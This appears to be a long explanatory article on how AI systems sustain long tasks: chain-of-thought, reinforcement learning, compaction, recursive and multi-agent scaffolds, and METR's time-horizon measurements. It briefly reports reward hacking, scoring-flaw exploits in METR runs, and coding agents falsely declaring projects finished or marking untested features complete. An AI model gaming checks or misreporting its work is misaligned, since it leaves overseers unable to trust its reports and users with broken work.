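The shop's engineer has to know how payment systems and businesses work, pick out a few promising explanations from a huge number, and notice when her own fix has caused a new fault. MYCIN contained expert knowledge of infections but could not detect when a case fell outside it. AlphaZero was very good at search, but it could represent only positions on a board. Shakey could recover from a failed push because its designers had listed nearly everything that could go wrong in its rooms. These abilities depend on each other. Broad knowledge is of little use to a program that cannot find the relevant part of it, and a program can recover only from errors it can recognise.

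NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days in May 1999, came unusually close to combining them. It planned and carried out its own activities, and used a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults and find ways around them. Engineers simulated failures, including a stuck thruster valve, and it handled them correctly. But two parts of its software got stuck waiting for each other, and it failed to switch off the engine on schedule. The model covered valves, switches and sensors but not this kind of software fault, so engineers on the ground had to find it.

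## How do today's systems keep a line of reasoning going?

Language models learn from text much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had to write down by hand. At first, though, they were poor at following a line of reasoning. In 2021 a large model could write a short program that worked and then fail to predict what the program would print. Since then, researchers have taught models to write out their reasoning and used reinforcement learning to make successful ways of reasoning more common. They have also built software that lets an agent keep working after its context window is full.

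### From scratchpads to reasoning models

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure partly to how people used the models. Users asked for the answer at once, so the model had to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers, however hard the problem was. Nye and colleagues instead trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. Each line takes only a small calculation, and the model can read the carried 1 from the text instead of keeping it in its internal activity.

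The researchers trained the models on numbers of up to eight digits. On nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. On polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. But the method needed many examples with written-out steps, which the researchers had to supply for each kind of task. After training on only 374 real Python problems, a model that traced each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

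Early the next year, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large enough model needs no special training for this. The researchers put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated them. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), then solved 56.9% of a set of school-level word problems, up from 17.9%. A version with 8 billion parameters got slightly worse. A model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered at once, so the content of the steps mattered. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either.

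The gains shrank as problems got longer. In one test, PaLM had to join the last letters of several words. With two-word examples in the prompt, it was right 99% of the time on two words, 95% on three and 63% on four. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought check whether one step follows from another or keep alternative solutions available. Tidy worked solutions also give a model that imitates them few examples of going back to correct a mistake.

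OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, or 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% (9.3% according to the post's appendix). o1's accuracy rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI plotted the computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the amount of computation. Researchers still disagree about how long adding computation will keep improving results.

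OpenAI gave few details of the training. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training.

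### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

DeepSeek's procedure starts with a verifiable task, such as a maths problem with a single number as its answer. The model writes 16 separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. The checking program rewards attempts that reach the right answer in the right format. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. The size of the push depends on an attempt's advantage:

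A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts and s is their standard deviation. DeepSeek also limits how far a single update can move the model. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning. In large-scale training, a model tends to find wrong answers that such a judge scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to fool. This is one reason the method has worked best on tasks whose answers can be checked.

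The procedure can strengthen the habits of checking one's work and going back, even though nothing in it mentions either. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one example, the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

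Suppose 12 of 16 attempts write down one combination and stop, and two of them happen to be right. The other four check their first try, find that 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 makes only 17, and try something else. Two of these four end up right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The attempts that checked average +0.58, and those that didn't average −0.19. Phrases like "that is too low, so try another" therefore become more common in the next batch of attempts.

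DeepSeek saw something similar in R1-Zero. The model's answers grew longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. In one attempt at an algebra problem, it stopped partway through and started again from the original equation.

This only works if the model already checks its work sometimes. Gandhi and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers showed Llama examples of backtracking before the training, it caught up with Qwen, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help.

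That fits an earlier disappointment at Meta, which Ross Taylor describes in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a recorded talk he gave with Chengxi Taylor. The two run the London company General Reasoning. Ross Taylor previously led work on reasoning at Meta, where his team rewarded Llama 2 for answers that a program could check. The model's scores improved, but it never began to reflect or backtrack. He attributes the later successes to better starting models, more computation and larger context windows. The experiments were never published, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

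### Why long tasks are harder to train on

Suppose the online shop is moving to a new payment service. An agent spends ten hours and 2,000 actions changing every part of the shop's program that takes or refunds money. At the end, the tests pass or fail. DeepSeek's method would give all 2,000 actions the same advantage. A successful attempt might include an hour of useless work, which training would reinforce, and a failed attempt might contain only one bad action, but training would discourage the good ones too. These errors average out over enough attempts, but longer attempts give a noisier signal, so training needs more attempts.

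If all 16 attempts fail, each one's reward equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this happens in about 85% of groups. A developer can start with easier tasks, but then the model practises on shorter tasks than the ones it is supposed to learn.

Long attempts also slow down training. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken ten hours, 10,000 agents working at once would have needed more than seven months. To avoid leaving the computers that update the model idle for much of that time, developers train on whichever attempts have already finished. By the time a ten-hour attempt ends, the version of the model that produced it is out of date, and actions that worked for that version may not suit the current one. Chengxi Taylor said in the talk that General Reasoning can normally accept a lag of up to eight updates.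 If the company updated its model every 15 minutes, a ten-hour attempt would lag by 40 updates. The acceptable lag depends on the set-up, though. DeepSeek used each batch of R1-Zero's attempts for 16 updates in a row.

One remedy is a critic, a second model that estimates the chance of success from the current situation, much as AlphaZero's network estimated who would win. Suppose the critic gives the payment job a 30% chance at the start. The agent finds every place where the program requests a payment, and the estimate rises to 50%. It then overwrites a settings file, which brings the estimate down to 35%, and restores the file, which brings it back to 50%. Finally the tests pass. Training can credit these actions with +20, −15, +15 and +50 points. The credits add up to 70, the difference between the final result and the first estimate, so the critic has divided one distant reward among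 the actions that led to it. In symbols, the credit for an action is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V is the critic's estimate, r is any immediate reward and γ is the discount factor (1 in this example).

A critic also lets training begin before an attempt is over, because developers can use its latest estimate in place of the final result. But the critic is a second model that developers have to train, and its mistakes affect what the agent learns. If the critic gives too much credit for finding the payment requests, the agent will learn to spend too long looking for them.

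A critic can also judge a single attempt, whereas a group method has to wait for the slowest of its 16 attempts. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. On a sample of 200 tasks from the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the paper's method, which uses a critic, scored 66.4% and a group method scored 61.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line jobs, the scores were 26.2% and 21.3%. The critic does not account for all of the method's performance, however. The method also uses a separate rule that gives each token equal weight in training, and without that rule its score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 60.0%.

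Agents also need training environments to practise in, which are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a way of scoring the result. General Reasoning offers more than 350 of them on one platform. It also built KellyBench, in which an agent develops models to bet on a season of Premier League football. Every leading model the company had tested by the time of the talk lost money on average. Chengxi Taylor's explanation is that AI companies train mostly on coding and procedural tasks, where few solutions are acceptable. A season of betting allows far more strategies, and the agent has to act under uncertainty and against people with different beliefs.

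### Summarising and continuing

The payment job will also outgrow the agent's context window. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the general problem using x, the full record of the work so far, and Π, a rule that selects what the model sees. The model computes its next token from Π(x) alone. Summaries, retrieval and recursive calls are different choices of Π. Today's models do not normally keep learning after training, so a fact that Π leaves out cannot affect the next decision unless the model learned it in training.

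Compaction is the most common method. In Li and colleagues' version, GLM-4.5-Air has a context window of about 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 are left, the software prompts the model to summarize the goal, the actions so far, the important observations, the unsolved errors and the likely next steps. It then starts a new context with the instructions, the summary and an exact copy of the last two exchanges. The software can do this up to three times, so the model can work through roughly four windows of text.

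Early in the payment job, the agent reads in the new service's manual that it rejects repeated identifiers for only 24 hours. The agent's summary leaves out the time limit and includes only that every request carries an identifier and that the service rejects repeats. That is enough for the checkout, which retries within seconds. Six hours later the agent reaches the monthly subscriptions, where the program waits three days before retrying a request that got no reply. The agent relies on the identifier there too, but the service no longer rejects the repeat by then, and some customers pay twice. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later, and in a long task that often depends on work that hasn't started yet.

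Li and colleagues varied the model that wrote the summaries and used GLM-4.7-Flash for all the other work. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on the summariser.

They then trained one model to do both the work and the summaries, rewarding both according to the final result. This raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with the same model using compaction without this training. Its summaries became longer and more detailed during training. It also did slightly better than a version trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, which scored 64.0% and 22.1%. A model evidently doesn't make full use of a long window, so a good summary can be more useful than the complete record.

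Models have to learn to work from summaries. After ordinary reinforcement learning, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 52.5% on SWE-bench Verified without compaction and 48.2% with it. AI companies now include compaction in training. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to use compaction to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in a single task. The Chinese company Z.ai used Li and colleagues' method to train GLM-5.2.

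The final result is a crude measure of a summary's quality, because many later actions also affect that result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) added a more direct test by checking whether the agent goes on to behave as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, the software computes the probabilities of the tokens the agent writes twice, once from the summary and once from the original text. The smaller the difference, the higher the summary's reward. *RECAP* also uses this comparison to train the agent to choose later actions closer to those it would have chosen with the full text.

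With a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this improved on training with the final result alone by 4.6 percentage points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. In the payment job, the method would penalise a summary that left out the 24 hours if the agent reached the subscriptions before its next compaction. But Jiang and colleagues end the comparison at the next compaction, so it would miss a detail that matters only later.

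### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also keep information in files, where it remains intact however many times the context is summarized. Anthropic describes a scaffold in which one agent turns a product description into a list of tasks. A coding agent then works through the list one feature at a time and leaves files that record its progress for the next session. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, lists failures that occur when an agent works across several sessions. Some agents attempt too much at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken, undocumented code. In a later session, an agent may see how much is already there and declare the whole project finished. Agents also mark features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

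Some scaffolds start a fresh agent with a structured handoff file instead of carrying a summary forward. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers did this for long coding jobs, and notes that under compaction a model can become cautious as it nears the limit of its context window.

The agent could have saved the shop's subscriptions by writing a line about the 24 hours in a notes file and rereading it at the right moment. But notes can go out of date. Suppose the agent records in the second hour that it builds each identifier from the order number, then in the fourth hour starts including the date as well. If it doesn't update the file, in the next session it will build identifiers that don't match the ones already in use.

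With retrieval, the scaffold stores the manual, the program and the agent's earlier work, and the agent searches them when it needs something, so it doesn't have to decide in advance what to keep. But it still has to work out what to search for and when. A search for "subscription retry" may not find a passage headed "identifier expiry", and an agent that has concluded the identifiers already solve the problem has no reason to search.

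An archive of finished work can save an agent from repeating itself. But if the agent can look up an existing answer during a test, a high score no longer shows that it can do the reasoning, according to the talk AI Engineer published. In a research project, however, the agent is meant to build on earlier results.

### Recursive calls

In a recursive system, a model passes parts of a problem to copies of itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the entire input as a variable in a programming environment, outside the context window. At first the model receives only a short description of this variable, such as its length and opening words. It writes code to look at parts of the text, and this code can call a copy of the model on any part. A loop of a few lines can call thousands of copies. The code stores their answers in other variables, and the main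 model receives only a short extract of whatever the code prints. Once the main model has put together a final answer, the program returns that answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini as the copies. They compared it with GPT-5 alone, with a compaction agent and with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that had the text in a file. The scores are percentages:

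| Task and input length | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode with a file | Recursive, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a program (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting nearly every entry in a list (131,000 tokens) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
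| Finding all matching pairs of entries (32,000 tokens) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

The comparison puts compaction at a disadvantage, because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries to save money. On the first two tasks, the coding agent did slightly better than the recursive system, so most of the benefit there came from keeping the text out of the context window. The recursive system was far ahead on the pairs task, where an answer may depend on any two entries. It scored 43.9% even without calling copies, and 76.0% with three levels of copies.

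These are tests of long inputs more than of long-horizon reasoning, since most of the work divides into separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues also tried LongCoT-mini, whose problems have parts that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and the recursive version solved 50.6%. The recursive version raised the score from 36.6% to 93.0% on chess and from 53.6% to 86.7% on logic, but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. With hints about how to divide the problems, its score rose to 32.0% on mathematics, 46.0% on computer science and 65.6% overall. The model could solve many of the parts but often could not identify them. The hints served much the same purpose as the recipes that people wrote for planners in the 1970s.

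Recursion can also multiply errors and costs. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48.0% to 26.0% when copies could call further copies. The model often made mistakes in its code, and so did the copies. With GPT-5, a typical run cost less than asking the model directly, but a few very long runs made the average cost higher. Training helps with some of these problems. After training on 1,000 examples of recursive runs on unrelated tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28.3% across the four tasks in the table and ran more than three times as fast.

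For the payment job, the agent could write a loop that gives each of the shop's 900 files to a copy and asks whether the file requests payments and attaches an identifier. No single context window has to hold the whole program. The copy that reads the subscriptions file correctly answers yes to both questions. It also reads that the program waits three days before repeating a request, but neither question covers this, so the information is lost with the copy's context.

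### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can have different roles and work at the same time. For applications that take several hours to build, Anthropic uses a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator. An evaluator can catch a feature that the generator marked as finished but didn't test. Each agent also has its own context window, so a long search by one doesn't fill up the other agents' windows.

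Extra agents do not always add much. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. One might expect a larger gain, since web searches are easy to divide among agents. When a task is harder to divide, agents have to share what they learn, as those on the Fermat project did through their map of theorems.

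If the shop gives the checkout to one agent and the subscriptions to another, the first may read about the 24 hours and have no reason to mention it. The two may also make reasonable but incompatible choices. One might treat the reply "duplicate" as a successful payment and the other as a failure, so the shop would deliver some orders and cancel others after the same reply. An evaluator that places test orders with both kinds of payment would probably find that fault within minutes. To find the subscription fault, it would have to repeat a request more than a day after the first, or set the test system's clock forward.

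## How long a task can AI systems complete today?

Chains of thought, compaction and teams of agents have all lengthened the tasks that AI systems can finish. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take humans. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of a few seconds. By November 2026, the strongest models had reached about a working week on software tasks whose results a computer can check. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but the figure for any one model is rough.

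### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Agents at the time seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps, so a task's length was a good guide to whether they could complete it. The best models almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours.

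METR starts with a set of tasks, each with a program that scores the result. The set it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and instead used a value supplied by an expert.

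Next, the AI attempts every task, typically six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply the curve falls. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from one hour to two. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one exercise do not dominate the result.

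In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. LessWrong user tdo (2025) quotes both figures in *tdko's Shortform*. An 80% success rate requires (t/h)^β = 1/4. Since 25/137 is about 0.18, β is about 0.815. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on 98% of one-minute tasks, 89% of ten-minute tasks, 36% of tasks lasting 4 hours 34 minutes and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

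A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Other models are similarly consistent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, an AI would get the same result on every run about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. Running an AI again on the same task therefore adds less information than trying it on a new one.

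### From seconds to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
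| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Every row except the last comes from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. For this release, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and repaired or removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. The revision raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, with no change to the model, and lowered the figure for this version of GPT-4 by 35%. It also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

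In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the table's figures for late 2025 are probably a little high. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. The set contained only 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few left for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours,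 but by early March that looked far too low.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurement with tasks of up to 200 hours, or five working weeks. It estimates that the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

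Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year. At the ends of the interval, a doubling time of 4.9 months gives about fivefold growth and one of 2.1 months gives more than fiftyfold.

Longer tasks are also much more expensive to test. METR's earlier tasks typically had about four human attempts each. Four attempts at a 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work, or $80,000 at $100 an hour, and some might fail and give no usable time. The AI runs also need more computation. A few hundred tasks of this length would cost tens of millions of dollars, so measurements for the longest tasks will probably rely on few tasks and on estimated human times.

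Even a short extrapolation is uncertain. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring it to nearly 190 hours by July 2027. But the 95% interval runs from about 120 to 560 hours, even if growth stays steady. METR could not measure most of that range with tasks that stop at 200 hours.

### What a time horizon does not mean

METR times people who are new to the project, so a horizon of one working week refers to tasks that would take such a person a week. It does not measure how long an agent runs or how much an experienced employee does in a week. It also cannot be converted into a share of jobs, because most jobs include work that no program can score.

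METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves differ greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can handle a week of programming might manage only minutes of some other kind of work.

In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR itself applied the method to questions about videos, the time people needed had little connection with whether AI succeeded. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

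*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles that people solve by programming. The method ranked the models sensibly. But according to the paper, the resulting horizons shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of a model, because they depend on the people used for comparison, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

The growth rate may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on the tasks in METR's November update that require judgement.

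### How accurate are the individual horizons?

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its results depend on the way it analyses them. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because that model was closest to the limit of the task set.

When METR altered its data to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, including those the model had failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even occasional failures there make the best-fitting curve shallower. A shallower curve drops to 80% success at shorter task lengths but reaches 50% at longer ones. The altered data nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours, which means the original was only a little over one hour. For someone who needs dependable results, that figure is a better guide to what Opus 4.6 could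 do than the 12-hour one.

METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%. When METR tested the methods on families of tasks left out of the fitting, the most accurate one gave every model the same slope.

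The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning tasks account for nearly all of the difference. The public tasks may have been in the model's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the high scores are genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a result.

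The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be listed as one of the longest if its time was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

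*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but people who fail or give up would often have needed longer than those who finish. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. At face value, this would nearly cancel a 30% reduction, so METR's figures may not be too high overall, but they are still uncertain. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two skilled people, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

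Nguyen and Fithian questioned the more basic assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It works out how hard each exam question is, and how able each student is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In this case the AI models are the students:

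log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for all models. METR's method in effect assumes that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and estimated its shape from the data.

The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. So a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. A model needs far less improvement to go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the standard method by all 12 measures they used. Their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals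 for some models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

They also plotted ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's chart. METR therefore seems to have tracked the growth of ability well, even where its conversion into human time is inaccurate.

### How reliable is the doubling time?

The doubling time is less sensitive to most of these errors. ErnestScribbler treated the human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

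A constant error in the human times affects every model alike, so it doesn't change the doubling time. METR's figures rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is one doubling every 3.3 months. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, the true figures would be half an hour and six hours, which gives the same doubling time. An error that affects only the long tasks does change it, but not by much. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 30% lower, or 8.4 hours, the doubling time would be 3.9 months.

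METR may have had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, an error that might matter more but that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, the long tasks would take the engineers who timed the easy ones longer than METR recorded. If Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a typical engineer 24 hours, the doubling time over that year would be 2.6 months, and progress would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

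The doubling time also depends on the tasks and the starting date. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's original tasks and 131 days with the newer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The newer tasks gave about 196 days for models since 2019 but only 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate of 3.6 months from November 2026, or about 110 days, lies between the 89-day and 131-day figures. All of these figures imply rapid exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build the trend into the results.

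None of this shows how long the growth will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But growth that eventually levels off can also look exponential early on, and the data so far show no slowdown that could be used to estimate a ceiling.

The measure may also mean something different for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with the time people need, as it has for tasks of up to 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again between one week and five weeks, in which case a model might progress quickly from one-week tasks to five-week tasks without becoming much more capable.

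Cotra gives a reason to expect something like this. A team often benefits from dividing a month-long software project into parts, while several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test. If most projects consist of pieces that take a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. A project that would take one engineer a year might then count as much shorter, while a proof that depends on one mathematician's insight might not.

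## Does success on test tasks carry over to real projects?

A METR task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. Most people at work, including the engineer at the online shop, have neither. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how often agents succeed at jobs that the companies' own employees give them. The success rates are far lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons, although much of the difference may come from how each organisation measures performance.

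### Work that AI companies give to agents

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a delegated research task without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
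|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company arrived at its earlier figures. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and task length was the estimated time a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. For example, with 40 successes, 47 failures and 13 uncertain cases, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

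If we treat the two groups in the table as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's formula gives rough 50% time horizons of 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 21 minutes in October, which is one doubling every five months. The doubling time on METR's own tasks is 3.6 months, so progress on OpenAI's internal work looks slower but still fast.

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Udinmwen reported success rates of 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for complex coding on inference software. On the curve that fits OpenAI's October rates (β is about 0.66), a task would have to become 39 times as long for the success rate to fall that far. If the two kinds of task are of similar length, an average horizon for "research" is a poor guide to either.

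OpenAI also warns that its researchers changed what they delegate. This could account for part of the improvement and, in principle, all of it. If agents always succeeded at 70% of easy jobs and 20% of hard ones, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% once easy jobs grew from 6% to 52% of the total, but such a large shift in seven months is unlikely. Between January and August, researchers did use agents much more to monitor training runs, the work agents do best. They also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the rates.

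People still often help AI complete longer tasks. In the six months covered by the September edition, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

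### Naam's case against the benchmarks

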